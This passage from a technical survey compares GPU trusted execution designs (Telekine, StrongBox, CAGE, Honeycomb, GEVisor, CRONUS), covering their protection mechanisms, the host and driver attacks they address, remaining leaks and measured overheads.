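On the simulated network, Telekine takes as long to process one image as eight, which suggests that most of the time is spent waiting for messages and time slots. Large batches spread this delay over more images. The paper's headline inference overhead of 0% to 8% comes from batches of 64 between Dallas and Austin, where the measurements varied by more than the difference between Telekine and the baseline. For a single image, the slowdown was 6.6 to 10 times on that connection, depending on the neural network, and up to 13.7 times on the simulated one. The slowdown is therefore greatest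 for someone who submits one private photograph, although a wait of 200 to 270 milliseconds may still be acceptable for many uses.

The graph tests used Galois, a framework for irregular computations, and a map of roads in the United States:

| Algorithm | GPUs | Unprotected time (s) | Added by Telekine |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Breadth-first search | 1 | 54.1 | 18% |
| Shortest paths | 1 | 74.6 | 21% |
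| PageRank | 1 | 60.9 | 29% |
| Breadth-first search | 2 | 36.4 | 38% |
| Shortest paths | 2 | 42.8 | 41% |

Telekine's overhead is higher with two GPUs because they exchange data after every step. The data goes from one GPU to the client and then to the other GPU, crossing the network twice. Adding a second GPU makes the breadth-first search 1.49 times as fast without protection, but only about 1.27 times as fast under Telekine. A direct link between the GPUs would be much faster, but its traffic would also have to follow a fixed schedule, which Hunt and colleagues leave to future work.

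### What the host can still learn

The schedule reveals the type of program. An observer who counts launch commands can tell MXNet, with 512 every 15 milliseconds, from Galois, with 32. All the neural networks in the tests shared one schedule, so the observer can't tell which of them is training. Hunt and colleagues had already given a simpler example in *Isolation and Beyond*, where one program sends 8 KB every 5 milliseconds and another sends 4 KB every 2.5 milliseconds. Both use 1.6 MB per second, but the interval reveals which one is running. A user can hide the program type by choosing a more general schedule, but the program then runs more slowly.

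The host also sees when a job starts and stops. Telekine's client can disguise the total running time, but the user decides whether it does. Hunt and colleagues justify this by their finding that total time hardly helped to classify images. That finding doesn't apply to all programs, because the networks they tested perform nearly the same operations on every input. The graph algorithms each repeat a kernel until they reach a stopping condition, so their total time can depend heavily on the graph. For such a program, the user would have to keep the streams running for a fixed period after the work is done.

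A smaller leak may remain between the two streams. The GPU has to encrypt each outgoing buffer for the XferStream, so if a large application kernel occupies the whole GPU, the encryption waits and the copy leaves late. The host could then learn something about that kernel's running time, which Telekine is meant to hide. Hunt and colleagues did not see this in their benchmarks and think it would be hard to exploit. They expected that GPUs with strict priorities, or with the ability to interrupt a running kernel, would remove the leak.

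## StrongBox and CAGE: Arm GPUs that share the CPU's memory

Graviton, HIX, HETEE and Telekine all protect GPUs on separate cards with their own memory. Phones, other small devices and cars usually have an integrated GPU instead, which sits on the same chip or package as the CPU and uses the same main memory. Wang and Oswald list Arm's Mali and Qualcomm's Adreno GPUs as examples.

An attacker who controls the operating system can read matrix A on a separate card only by going through the card's MMIO range or running something on the GPU. With unified memory, A is in ordinary RAM, so the operating system can map that memory into its own address space and read it with a normal load instruction. It can edit the GPU's page tables the same way, because they are also in RAM. It can also program another device, such as a USB controller, to copy A by DMA. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2022) argue in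 *StrongBox* that designs for separate cards mainly have to guard a small range of GPU registers, while a design for unified memory has to guard a large part of main memory.

With unified memory, software can't replace the real GPU with an imitation, because there is no PCIe route between the CPU and the GPU for an attacker to change, and the GPU's registers have fixed physical addresses. HIX needed new CPU hardware to prevent this attack.

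### StrongBox's guard in the secure monitor

StrongBox relies on TrustZone, a security feature of Arm processors. TrustZone divides software into a normal world, which holds the usual operating system and applications, and a secure world, which holds a smaller operating system and trusted applications. A program called the secure monitor switches between the two and runs at the processor's highest privilege level.

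Deng and colleagues observed that a GPU driver can allocate memory and schedule tasks without reading the data. So they left the driver untrusted in the normal world and added a small runtime to the secure monitor. The design needs changes to the driver and the monitor's firmware but no new hardware.

Arm chips already had two ways to restrict access to memory, and neither was enough alone. The TrustZone Address Space Controller (TZASC) sits on the memory bus and can allow or refuse access for each device separately. But it supports only eight memory regions, and a program's buffers are scattered among pages that the driver still needs. Stage-2 translation controls access page by page. It passes the operating system's addresses through a second table, which the operating system lacks the privilege to change. Chip makers provide it for hypervisors, and most phones and similar devices leave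 it off. But it restricts only the CPU, so it can't stop a device's DMA.

StrongBox combines the two, along with the chip's interrupt controller:

| Rule while a confidential task runs | Hardware that enforces it |
|---|---|
| The operating system cannot use the GPU's registers | Stage-2 translation |
| The operating system cannot read or write the task's code and data | Stage-2 translation |
| The monitor checks every change the operating system makes to the GPU's page tables | Stage-2 translation, which traps the write |
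| Other devices cannot read or write task memory, or write to the GPU's page tables | TZASC |
| The GPU cannot reach the monitor's own memory | TZASC |
| The signal that a task has finished goes to the monitor | Interrupt controller |

### One task and three attacks

When the matrix program runs on a phone with StrongBox, the driver allocates buffers for A, B and C in a reserved area of RAM, builds the GPU's page table there, and loads A and B in encrypted form. It then holds back other GPU work, waits until the GPU is idle, and calls the monitor.

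The monitor first blocks the operating system's access to the GPU's registers and clears old address translations from every CPU core. It then reads the GPU's status registers to confirm that nothing else is running, and checks the whole page table for mappings that point outside the reserved area or use the same page twice. It locks each item before checking it, so an attacker can't change the item between the check and its use.

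Next, the monitor blocks the operating system and other devices from accessing the task's memory, decrypts A and B, and verifies the data and the multiplication code. The code's signature includes the task's position in the program, so the driver can't run tasks in the wrong order. Finally, the monitor writes the start command to the GPU and returns the CPU to the operating system, which can do other work during the multiplication.

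When the GPU finishes, its interrupt goes to the monitor. The monitor encrypts C, erases the decrypted inputs, reopens the memory and the registers, and returns the interrupt to the driver. If an attacker kills the program before this point, the decrypted data stays locked. StrongBox erases it before the next confidential program starts, so the device doesn't need a restart.

An attacker who controls the driver might map C to an unprotected page, so the GPU writes the result where the operating system can read it. The page-table check catches this before the task starts, and later changes trap into the monitor. Trying to read A directly from the CPU causes a stage-2 fault.

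The attacker might instead use a second GPU task to read the matrices. To submit it during the multiplication, the attacker would have to write to the GPU's registers, which stage-2 translation blocks. If the attacker starts the task earlier and has the driver report an idle GPU, the monitor finds the task in the status registers and ends the confidential program. If the attacker disguises the task as part of the victim's program, it fails the signature check. The attacker can also try to launch a separate confidential program, but StrongBox doesn't start it until the victim's program has finished and the monitor has cleaned up.

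If the attacker makes the USB controller read A by DMA, the request bypasses the CPU's page tables. The TZASC blocks the request because it comes from a device with no permission for that region.

### Keeping data decrypted between tasks

Many GPU programs run a long series of tasks, each using the previous task's results. Encrypting every buffer after each task and decrypting it for the next would be very slow. StrongBox can instead leave a buffer decrypted between tasks and block the operating system, the GPU and all other devices from accessing it until the next confidential task needs it.

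The difference was greatest for Gaussian Elimination, a program with 4,094 tasks. It took about 37 minutes when StrongBox encrypted everything each time, 52 seconds with the optimisation, and 49 seconds without any protection.

Programmers have to specify when each buffer is first and last used. A mistake shouldn't expose data, because StrongBox always locks a buffer before decrypting it and encrypts or erases it before unlocking it.

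### Measurements on a development board

Deng and colleagues built StrongBox on an Arm Juno R2 development board with 8 GB of memory and a Mali-T624 GPU, which Wang and Oswald's survey dates to 2013. They ran six programs from Rodinia, the benchmark set also used for HIX, and averaged 30 runs of each:

| Program | GPU tasks | Input and output (MB) | Unprotected (ms) | StrongBox (ms) | Added time |
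|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| K-nearest Neighbors | 1 | 0.5 | 55 | 61 | 11% |
| Pathfinder | 5 | 38.6 | 2,914 | 3,326 | 14% |
| LU Decomposition | 382 | 32.0 | 3,871 | 4,462 | 15% |
| Hotspot 3D | 500 | 32.0 | 5,046 | 5,692 | 13% |
| LavaMD | 1 | 87.3 | 13,643 | 14,626 | 7% |
| Gaussian Elimination | 4,094 | 64.0 | 49,431 | 51,753 | 5% |

Encryption and integrity checks take 10 to 11 ms per megabyte of input and output in every program, more than five times HIX's figure, though on a much less powerful machine. The modified driver adds about 0.4 to 0.6 ms per task in the three programs with hundreds or thousands of tasks. Together, these account for nearly all of the added time. As with HIX, the percentage overheads would probably be higher with a faster GPU.

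The paper's headline overhead range of 4.70% to 15.26% covers only these six programs. In a separate test of three small neural networks, the overhead was 2.80% for LeNet-5, 8.48% for SqueezeNet and 19.67% for MobileNet-v1. In these tests StrongBox kept the networks' inputs and outputs secret but only checked the weights for changes, so this setup would keep a user's photograph secret but not a company's model.

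The prototype used a pre-shared encryption key because the researchers assumed that the device's vendor would supply the attestation and key exchange. Arm's GPU runtime is closed source, so they had to reverse-engineer where a task's code begins and use unofficial documentation to work out its length. Supporting another GPU model might require repeating this work.

StrongBox also gives one program exclusive use of the GPU. Deng and colleagues argue in their follow-up paper that confidential tasks on phones are short, with face recognition typically taking less than a second, and that the CPU could draw the screen in the meantime. But a single task like LavaMD's would occupy the GPU for more than 13 seconds.

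### Attacks from the secure world

The 2022 version of StrongBox trusts everything in the secure world. In an extended 2024 journal paper, *Building a Lightweight Trusted Execution Environment for Arm GPUs*, Wang, Deng and colleagues concede that this left the first prototype open to attack. OP-TEE, a widely used secure-world operating system, had grown from 60,000 to 300,000 lines of code, and researchers kept finding vulnerabilities in such systems. An attacker who took one over could read normal-world memory, change the TZASC's settings or tamper with the monitor.

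The extended version stops this with a second stage-2 table, for the secure world. The table leaves out the monitor's memory, the task's memory, and the registers of the GPU, TZASC and interrupt controller, so the secure operating system can't reach any of them.

This feature arrived with Armv8.4, and no development board supported it at the time. Wang, Deng and colleagues therefore tested it in Arm's official simulator and estimated its overhead on the Juno board using the equivalent normal-world feature. General CPU benchmarks slowed by 0.14% on average. Older processors lack the feature, so users of those devices still have to trust the secure world.

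Neither version works on a device with a hypervisor, because a compromised hypervisor could change the stage-2 table. The journal paper suggested that the granule protection table, a feature of Arm's next architecture, could replace stage-2 translation.

### CAGE gives the GPU a different view of memory

*CAGE* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), from a team that overlaps heavily with StrongBox's, is designed around that feature. Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) adds two worlds to TrustZone's two. The realm world holds realms, which are protected environments such as confidential virtual machines, and the root world holds only the monitor.

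A granule protection table labels each block of physical memory, as small as 4 KB, as normal, secure, realm or root. The hardware checks this label on every access. Normal-world software can reach only normal memory, and realms can reach realm and normal memory. Only the monitor can reach root memory or change the labels. A hypervisor can't bypass the check by editing its own page tables, because the check applies to the final physical address.

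The same check can apply to devices through the SMMU, Arm's version of an IOMMU. But CCA treats a GPU as a normal-world device, so by default the GPU can't read a realm's data. Relabelling the data as normal in one shared table would expose it to the operating system too.

CAGE solves this by giving the GPU a separate table for each realm. While a realm's task runs, the GPU's table labels that realm's memory and the task's code as normal, and almost everything else as root. The tables for the CPU and the other devices label the same pages as realm memory, and the GPU's registers as root. The GPU can therefore read matrix A, but the operating system and the USB controller can't. The GPU can't read any other realm's memory, even if a malicious realm submits the task.

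Updating several tables takes time. CAGE saves time by having the CPU's and other devices' tables point to one shared section for the GPU's working memory, so the monitor changes each label only once. With eight tables, this cut update time by about 87%.

### The driver prepares a stub

StrongBox's driver handles the encrypted data, while CAGE's driver doesn't receive the data. Instead, it prepares a stub task, which has the code, page table and buffers of a normal task, but with a description of each buffer, such as its size, in place of the contents. The user sends A and B to the realm over an encrypted connection, along with a signature that covers the code, the descriptions and the task's position in the program.

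When the driver submits the stub, the monitor creates the real buffers and a real page table inside the realm and redirects the task to them. The monitor locks the GPU's registers and the reused parts of the stub, verifies the signature, confirms that the GPU is idle, and starts the task. The result C stays in the realm until the user collects it.

The data needs no encryption between the realm and the GPU, because the driver can never reach it. The code is not secret, since the driver needs it to build the stub. CAGE also reserves the GPU for one task at a time, not for a whole program, so realms can take turns. *ACAI*, by Sridhara, Bertschi and colleagues, is also designed for CCA but runs the driver inside the confidential virtual machine.

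Both designs add little trusted code. CAGE adds 1,301 lines to the monitor, and Wang, Zhang and colleagues count about 1,200 for StrongBox. Arm's driver for this GPU, by comparison, has about 30,000 lines. But both designs also depend on the rest of the monitor, which has around 400,000 lines. CAGE needs another 2,000 to 26,000 lines of software to isolate realms from one another on the CPU.

### What the CAGE prototypes could measure

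No processor with the required CCA features was available, so Wang, Zhang and colleagues built two prototypes. The first ran in Arm's simulator, which includes granule checks but had no suitable GPU model, so they used a simulated device that reads and writes memory by DMA instead. The second ran on the Juno board, which has a real Mali GPU but no granule checks. On that board, they replaced CCA's instructions with older ones that should take about as long.

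On the Juno board, CAGE slowed the same six Rodinia programs by 0.58% to 5.31%, averaging 2.45%. It slowed the three neural networks by 1.24% to 7.64%, even though it also kept the weights secret. These figures include the time spent updating the tables but not the time for the checks that real hardware would perform on memory accesses. According to the paper, both protected and unprotected programs might run slightly slower on a real CCA chip.

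CAGE's advantage over StrongBox also depends on what each test timed. StrongBox's results include decrypting the input and encrypting the output. In CAGE's tests, the data was already in the realm when timing began, so the results exclude any decryption there. CAGE does save work when a realm produces its own data or reuses the same data many times, but the gap would be smaller for a single job on data from outside.

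Wang, Zhang and colleagues found another obstacle in existing chips. CAGE needs the GPU to have its own granule table, but an SMMU supports only one table for all the devices connected to it, and several chips connect many devices to a single SMMU. On such a chip, opening a realm's memory to the GPU would presumably also open it to those other devices. The claim that CAGE needs no hardware changes therefore holds only for chips that give the GPU its own SMMU. The researchers ask Arm to support a separate table for each device.

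### Attacks that both designs leave out

StrongBox's threat model excludes physical attacks. This matters more than it did for Graviton because the decrypted data is in the device's ordinary RAM and a phone is easy to steal. CAGE could use the memory encryption planned for CCA chips against cold-boot attacks, in which a thief reads what remains in the memory chips after a restart, but the researchers couldn't test this because their simulator lacked the feature. Encryption alone would not stop an attacker from restoring an old copy of the data, and the CAGE paper leaves attacks on the memory bus to future work.

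Both designs also leave side channels out of scope. The untrusted driver still schedules every task and regains the GPU when the task ends, so it can time each one. Telekine was built to prevent this kind of leak. An attacker's programs on the CPU share memory bandwidth with the GPU, so they might be able to detect how much of it a confidential task uses. Neither team tested these attacks.

Denial of service is also out of scope, which could be a safety problem in a car, where a delayed result may be as harmful as a wrong one. Wang, Wang and Zhang (2023) address it with AvaGPU, which schedules CPU and GPU work together inside a TEE. While an urgent confidential task runs on the CPU, AvaGPU also prioritizes the GPU work that the task depends on. A 2025 extension of CAGE, *Building Confidential Accelerator Computing Environment for Arm CCA*, applies shadow tasks and granule checks to FPGAs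 as well, which are chips whose circuits users can reconfigure.

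## Honeycomb and GEVisor: software protection for unmodified GPUs

A cloud provider can't use Graviton or HIX until a chip maker builds the new hardware and the provider buys it, which takes years. Wu and colleagues, who designed GEVisor, add that a flaw in such hardware would probably remain until the next product replaced it. GEVisor and Honeycomb, both from 2023, therefore use software to protect work on existing GPUs.

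GEVisor is a small hypervisor that controls which software can reach the memory an application uses to communicate with the GPU. *Honeycomb* (Mai, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) instead checks the machine code of every GPU kernel before it runs and rejects any that might access memory it shouldn't. Both designs still need security features in the CPU.

### Proving that a kernel stays in bounds

Honeycomb lets applications that don't trust each other share an AMD GPU. It divides each application's GPU address space into four regions. The application's kernels can freely modify only the private region, at the bottom of the address space. A read-only region holds the kernels' code and arguments, so a kernel can't change its own code after Honeycomb checks it. A read-write region holds values that don't fit in registers, and a protected region holds Honeycomb's own data.

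A program called the validator enforces these limits. Suppose an application has a kernel that multiplies every number in an array by k:

i = 256 × block + thread

if i < n, then a[i] = k × a[i]

The GPU runs this kernel with 100 blocks of 256 threads, and each number takes up 4 bytes. The validator works from the machine code, not the source code. It traces how the kernel computes each value and reconstructs the address that each thread accesses:

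address = a + 1,024 × block + 4 × thread

Blocks are numbered from 0 to 99 and threads from 0 to 255, so the highest address is a + 101,376 + 1,020 = a + 102,396. The access covers 4 bytes, so the kernel can touch at most the 102,400 bytes that start at a. If the private region ends just below address P, every access is safe as long as a ≤ P − 102,400.

The application chooses *a* only when it launches the kernel, so the developer supplies this inequality as a precondition, along with the limits on the block and thread numbers. The validator proves that the kernel is safe whenever the preconditions hold. Honeycomb checks them against the actual arguments at every launch and the launch fails if they are false, so a malicious developer gains nothing by supplying a false precondition.

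The proof is simple because the address is an affine expression, a sum in which each variable has a constant multiplier, so its largest value is always at the ends of the variables' ranges. In real machine code, the kernel often loads the block size of 256 from memory. The validator can still treat it as a constant if it comes from the read-only region.

The test i < n doesn't help with the proof because the validator does not analyse each path through a program separately. It has to show that the access would be safe for all 25,600 threads, even if n is much smaller.

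The validator also rejects kernels that read a register before writing to it, which stops them from picking up another program's leftover values. Di Pietro and colleagues had found leftover data in shared memory too, but Mai and colleagues list no similar rule for shared memory. Finally, the validator requires every branch to lead to a fixed, valid instruction.

### When the validator cannot prove a bound

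If the kernel instead writes to a[b[i]], the address depends on the contents of the array b, which the validator doesn't track. The validator rejects the kernel until the developer adds a runtime check of the index before each use.

The 23 applications tested had 149 kernels with 11,332 memory instructions, and needed 107 runtime checks. Two neural networks, ResNet18 and the language model BERT, needed no checks because their matrix operations access memory in regular patterns. Training a small GPT model with NanoGPT needed 44 checks, all in sorting kernels that took less than 0.02% of the running time. Checks were more common in the scientific programs of the SPEC ACCEL benchmark set, where 9 of the 19 programs needed them.

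The validator also rejects some safe kernels because of how the compiler translated them. In one benchmark, the compiler turned −1 − x into a single instruction that inverts every bit of x, which gives the same result. The validator could not interpret that instruction, so the researchers had to rewrite the source code.

A more powerful tool could prove more than Honeycomb's validator does. *KernelArmor* (2026), for example, uses a verifier that relies on the theorem prover Z3 to establish the memory and thread safety of CUDA programs. Mai and colleagues decided against a theorem prover because it would become part of the TCB, and Z3 alone has about 525,000 lines of code, compared with about 12,300 in their validator. Many of the other GPU verifiers listed in *Formalizing PTX in Lean to Prove GPU Kernel Correctness* (2026) look for different faults, such as threads that interfere with one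 another's data.

*Guardian* (Pavlidakis, Vasiliadis and colleagues, 2024) isolates applications without proofs by adding two instructions to every load and store, which keep the address inside the application's own partition of GPU memory. Developers don't have to write preconditions, but programs using the machine-learning frameworks Caffe and PyTorch ran 9% slower on average. Guardian protects tenants from one another but not from a hostile host.

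### Monitors on both sides of the driver

Checking kernels does not by itself remove the driver from the TCB. *gpu_ext* (2025), for example, verifies small management programs before they run on a GPU, but still trusts the driver, the firmware and part of the compiler. A hostile driver could replace a validated kernel or map a victim's memory into an attacker's address space. Honeycomb uses two monitors to prevent both attacks.

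The application monitor runs inside each application's confidential virtual machine, at a higher privilege level than the guest operating system. It validates kernels when the application loads them, checks their preconditions at launch and controls the command queue.

The GPU and its driver run in a separate virtual machine on top of the driver monitor, a small hypervisor. The monitor intercepts everything the driver sends to the GPU and records which application owns each page of GPU memory. It blocks any page-table change that would map one application's page into another's address space, much as Graviton does inside the GPU.

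The driver monitor must also ensure that the driver starts the GPU correctly. Mai and colleagues found no public specification for this, so they recorded a normal startup and studied the driver's source code to work out which steps to allow. In the process they found five security bugs in AMD's driver, which its developers confirmed and fixed. Supporting another GPU model would presumably mean repeating much of this work.

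Data still crosses the PCIe bus encrypted, and a trusted GPU kernel handles the transfers. The GPU needs random numbers to agree on a key with the CPU, and Honeycomb derives them from the timing of memory reads on the card.

### Exchanging data without encryption

A self-driving car might use one company's software to receive video and another's to detect the edges of objects. In earlier GPU TEEs, two such applications could exchange data only through an encrypted buffer in host memory, even if both ran on the same GPU. Honeycomb can copy the data directly within GPU memory.

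Honeycomb places a shared buffer in the sender's protected region and the receiver's read-only region. The sender calls a trusted function to copy data into the buffer. After that, neither the sender's nor the receiver's kernels can change the data, though the receiver's kernels can read it.

This depends on validation because the trusted function and the sender's kernels share an address space. Page tables that let the function write to the buffer would normally let the kernels write there too, but the validator has already rejected any kernel that might do so. Every other application on the GPU has passed the same check. The prototype identifies the two ends of an exchange only by their addresses, and Mai and colleagues leave finer access control to future work.

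In a test with one 4K video frame, the pipeline took 679 microseconds with direct exchange and 18,579 with an encrypted buffer on the host. Edge detection took 617 microseconds, so nearly all the difference came from moving and encrypting the data.

Direct exchange was 2 to 529 times faster than the encrypted alternative, depending on message size, and the paper's headline figure is the top of that range. Direct exchange peaked at about 233 GB per second with 32 MB messages, which were small enough for the GPU's cache to help. The encrypted alternative peaked at about 411 MB per second, limited by how fast the CPU could encrypt. The transfer tests used only one CPU core for encryption, so using more cores might narrow the gap.

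### What the Honeycomb prototype measured

The test server had two AMD EPYC processors and a Radeon RX 6900 XT with 16 GB of memory. The researchers had not yet enabled memory protection for the virtual machine (VM) containing the GPU driver, because passing the card through to a protected VM was difficult. The host could therefore have tampered with the driver monitor.

The paper also says the prototype secured the path to the GPU with SEV-TIO, an AMD technology for connecting devices to confidential virtual machines. SEV-TIO needs support from both the CPU and the device, and it is unclear how a graphics card from 2020 could have provided it.

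Under Honeycomb, the 23 applications took between 0.89 and 1.27 times as long as on AMD's standard software. These figures include both the overhead of protection and the effect of Honeycomb's own driver. The new driver alone, which lacks optimisations for large copies, slowed the slowest program, an edge detector, by 18%. The driver can also hide the overhead of protection. Encrypting transfers slowed a breadth-first search by 42%, because the search made 108,000 transfers of 400 bytes each, but its total slowdown was at most 27%.

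Under Honeycomb, BERT ran 2% slower and NanoGPT showed no slowdown. Both spend most of their time on matrix multiplications, which used the same kernels as before. Programs with many short kernels slow down more, because launching an empty kernel took 25 microseconds instead of 13. Runtime checks slowed LavaMD, a molecular simulation, by 19%, mostly because of one check inside a nested loop. Moving that check to the outer loop removed the slowdown.

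Validation happens only once, when a program loads. It took at most about 30 ms for a single kernel and 162 ms for all of NanoGPT's kernels.

The paper puts Honeycomb's TCB at just over 82,000 lines of code, including about 51,000 in the Rust runtime. This total is 18 times smaller than the Linux kernel with its GPU driver, or 23 times smaller if AMD's GPU software outside the kernel is also counted.

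The count omits the Linux kernel inside each application's virtual machine. That kernel can't send unchecked work to the GPU, but it could presumably still read the application's data on the CPU.

### GEVisor guards the buffers instead of encrypting them

With GEVisor, the application and its GPU runtime run in an SGX enclave. Unlike HIX, GEVisor leaves the driver in the untrusted operating system. The driver still creates GPU contexts and allocates buffers, but GEVisor stops it from reading or changing their contents. GEVisor does not check GPU kernels.

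To send matrix A to the GPU, the enclave's runtime passes GEVisor the virtual addresses of its DMA buffer and its MMIO region. GEVisor looks up the physical addresses itself and records each pair in a table with the enclave's ID. It then blocks access to those pages with extended page tables, Intel's equivalent of the stage-2 translation that StrongBox used.

When software tries to access one of these pages, the CPU switches to GEVisor. GEVisor allows the access only if the enclave ID, virtual address and physical address all match the table. HIX makes much the same comparisons, but in new CPU hardware.

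GEVisor grants access to the buffers per CPU core, not per enclave, so it has to withdraw access whenever the enclave stops. Otherwise, the next program on that core could read the buffers. GEVisor also uses a second table, which records the enclave that owns each GPU context and its memory, to stop the driver from mapping those pages into another context.

GEVisor also has to stop other devices from reaching the buffers. It sets up the IOMMU to prevent overlapping DMA and intercepts the CPU's input and output instructions to catch changes to PCIe addresses. On PCIe machines, the operating system can also change these addresses through memory-mapped registers, a method that Wu and colleagues do not discuss.

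With these restrictions in place, matrix A can sit in the DMA buffer and cross the PCIe bus unencrypted. The restrictions protect it from other software, but someone with a probe on the PCIe or memory bus could read A or change a launch command without detection. Wu and colleagues exclude physical attacks and accept weaker protection in return for speed. HIX also excluded physical attacks, but it encrypted bulk transfers, so a probe on the bus would not have revealed A.

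Intercepting every access would be slow because each one requires four switches between the enclave, the operating system's mode and the hypervisor. To avoid this, GEVisor can reserve some CPU cores for itself. The enclave queues its access requests, and those cores process them in batches while the enclave keeps working.

### A small hypervisor and its proofs

GEVisor has about 3,800 lines of code, few enough for Wu and colleagues to verify much of it formally. They proved that, in their model of the design, a hostile driver can't learn or influence an enclave's GPU data. They then used an automatic tool to check the code itself. The tool couldn't handle the loops that look up addresses in page tables, so the researchers inspected that part by hand. This exception is important because GEVisor relies on those lookups to protect the right pages.

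The 3,800 lines also don't include the GPU runtime inside the enclave or the software that launches GEVisor, though both are in the TCB. The launch software starts GEVisor after the machine has booted and records a measurement of it in a security chip, so most of the boot code stays out of the TCB. A remote user receives linked attestations of the hypervisor and the enclave, but neither covers the GPU.

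### The overhead of GEVisor

Wu and colleagues report average overheads of 13.1% for neural networks and 18% for Rodinia programs. The abstract describes these as overheads over native GPU computation, but the evaluation compares GEVisor with programs already running in an SGX enclave without GPU protection. The paper also gives times for unmodified Gdev, the GPU software that HIX used as its baseline:

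| Network | Unmodified Gdev (s) | Enclave without GEVisor (s) | Enclave with GEVisor (s) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AlexNet | 16 | 22 | 25 |
| ResNet50 | 12 | 16 | 18 |
| ResNet101 | 15 | 20 | 21 |
| ResNet152 | 20 | 30 | 33 |
| DenseNet201 | 9 | 12 | 14 |
| ResNeXt50 | 11 | 15 | 17 |
| ResNeXt152 | 21 | 26 | 29 |
| VGG-conv | 14 | 23 | 25 |
| VGG-16 | 51 | 69 | 78 |

Compared with unmodified Gdev, the protected networks took about 55% longer on average. Wu and colleagues call their 13.1% overhead much better than the 33% of an encryption-based design, citing Graviton. The two figures aren't comparable, because Graviton's uses an unprotected baseline and leaves out any overhead from SGX.

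GEVisor's transfers were also slow, even though it did not encrypt them. In a matrix multiplication test, the multiplication itself ran at full speed, but GEVisor doubled the time to copy 4 MB to the GPU, from 5 to 10 ms, and the time to copy 4 MB back, from 30 to 60 ms. Wu and colleagues attribute the slow return copy to the monitoring that keeps GPU contexts apart. The added time was 1.25 ms per megabyte to the GPU and 7.5 ms per megabyte back, compared with about 1.9 ms per megabyte for HIX, which encrypted its data. The machines and transfer sizes were different, but the result only weakly supports giving up encryption.

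The tests used an Intel Core i7-8700K and a GTX Titan Black, the GPU model used in Graviton's published results, although the abstract mentions a newer Pascal card. When two enclaves shared the GPU, programs took about 52% longer than when two unprotected programs shared it.

### What the software designs trust and exclude

Unlike Graviton's GPU, Honeycomb's has no factory key to prove its identity, so users must know what hardware the server contains and which slot the GPU occupies. They must also trust the validator to interpret every machine instruction correctly, because a mistake could lead it to approve a hostile kernel. Graviton doesn't need a validator, since its page tables confine a kernel whatever its code does.

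Honeycomb also needs a protected path to the GPU. If the server lacks SEV-TIO or a similar feature, the driver monitor can start before any untrusted software and configure the IOMMU and PCIe switches itself, including to block transfers between devices, for which HIX described no filter. But the machine's firmware then becomes part of the TCB, and only tamper detection can protect against physical attacks on the bus.

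Like Graviton, both designs assume that GPU memory is inside the GPU package, but the cards in both prototypes have separate memory chips on the circuit board. This mismatch matters more for Honeycomb, which is meant to withstand an attacker with physical access. Wang and Oswald describe another software design, LITE, that keeps data encrypted in GPU memory and decrypts it only inside the GPU chip.

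GEVisor accepts any GPU kernel, but Honeycomb excludes kernels that modify their own code or contain indirect branches, which jump to an address computed at run time. Mai and colleagues say that indirect branches are rare and that developers can replace them with a series of ordinary branches. *WarpGuard* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) found indirect calls or branches in 17 of 125 compiled CUDA artifacts. These were not a random sample, but it also found such code in public software, including programs that use NVIDIA's Fourier transform library.

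Most of the indirect branches he analysed had only one possible target, so someone with the source code could often replace them easily. A customer using a closed library would have to ask its vendor to make the change. Even with open software, Mai and colleagues found it hard to make PyTorch use their validated kernels, and eventually changed the runtime beneath it instead.

GEVisor's prototype supports only one GPU. The design also depends on a cloud provider willing to run GEVisor beneath its own software, and on firmware that Honeycomb's main design leaves out of the TCB. Confidential virtual machines, which are replacing SGX enclaves in the cloud, are designed to protect against a hostile hypervisor. Wu and colleagues say they could extend GEVisor to these machines, but they tested it only with ordinary virtual machines.

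## CRONUS: sharing accelerators among tenants who distrust each other

In most of the designs so far, an untrusted host or driver schedules work on the GPU, so it decides whose program runs, when it runs and what runs beside it. Wang, Huang and colleagues list the attacks this allows. For example, an attacker can reorder, repeat or drop a victim's tasks, or end one early. The attacker can also start a hostile task on the same accelerator to monitor the victim's task or read its memory through altered page tables.

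Graviton's message counts and StrongBox's signed task positions reveal when work has been reordered. They can't make the host provide processor time, so an attacker can still starve a program without reading any of its data.

If one trusted operating system holds the drivers for all of a server's accelerators, a flaw in one driver exposes the data on every other device, and a crash can stop them all. *CRONUS* (Jiang, Qi and colleagues, 2022) addresses this by giving each accelerator its own isolated software stack. It is also designed to let tenants share an accelerator and to support many types of accelerator without changing the hardware. Of the 51 designs that Wang, Huang and colleagues surveyed, 43 work with only one type.

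According to the paper, servers with accelerators produce ten times as many faults as CPU-only servers, although the conference slides give the figure as seven times. The slides also cite earlier research in which cloud GPUs averaged only 10% utilisation when tenants could not run side by side.

### One partition for each device

CRONUS runs in the secure world of Arm's TrustZone. Its secure partition manager, a small hypervisor, divides the secure world into partitions using the same Armv8.4 feature that the extended version of StrongBox used to restrict the secure operating system. Each partition has its own memory and exactly one device, either a CPU, a GPU or a neural processing unit (NPU, a chip specialised for neural networks).

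A micro OS in each partition contains the device's driver and a few basic functions. Programs run on top of it in micro enclaves, each handling one kind of computation. The matrix program from earlier would have a CPU enclave that decrypts A and B, and a GPU enclave that multiplies them.

A file called the manifest lists each enclave's device type, memory limit and code hashes, and the functions that others may call. The GPU enclave accepts calls only from the enclave that created it. The two agree on a secret when the GPU enclave starts, so an attacker can't later replace the GPU enclave with another that has the same ID number.

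The untrusted host chooses a partition for each request and supplies the micro OS images, so the user needs proof that it chose correctly. The attestation report covers the code of the enclaves and the micro OSes, the accelerator's public key, and the device tree, which describes how the hardware is connected. CRONUS rejects a device tree in which two devices have overlapping MMIO ranges or interrupts, and nobody can change the tree until the machine restarts.

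The accelerator signs its configuration with a factory key, as Graviton's GPU does. CRONUS therefore needs new hardware unless the accelerator already has such a key.

### How much code a tenant has to trust

Jiang and colleagues count 418,528 lines of code in a single trusted operating system with the standard CPU, GPU and NPU software. The corresponding parts of CRONUS are much smaller:

| Component | Original lines | Lines in CRONUS |
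|---|---:|---:|
| GPU driver | 194,927 | 52,912 |
| CPU operating system | 222,700 | 12,369 |
| NPU driver | 901 | 901 |
| Enclave manager and shared driver support | none | 6,434 |

A tenant who uses the CPU and the GPU has to trust about 71,700 of these lines, plus the secure monitor, the partition manager and the program's own libraries. Nearly all of the reduction comes from removing unused code, such as support for other GPU models. Putting the NPU driver in a separate partition reduces the code this tenant has to trust by only 901 lines. The partitions matter more for containing faults, though the reduction would be larger on a server with many large drivers.

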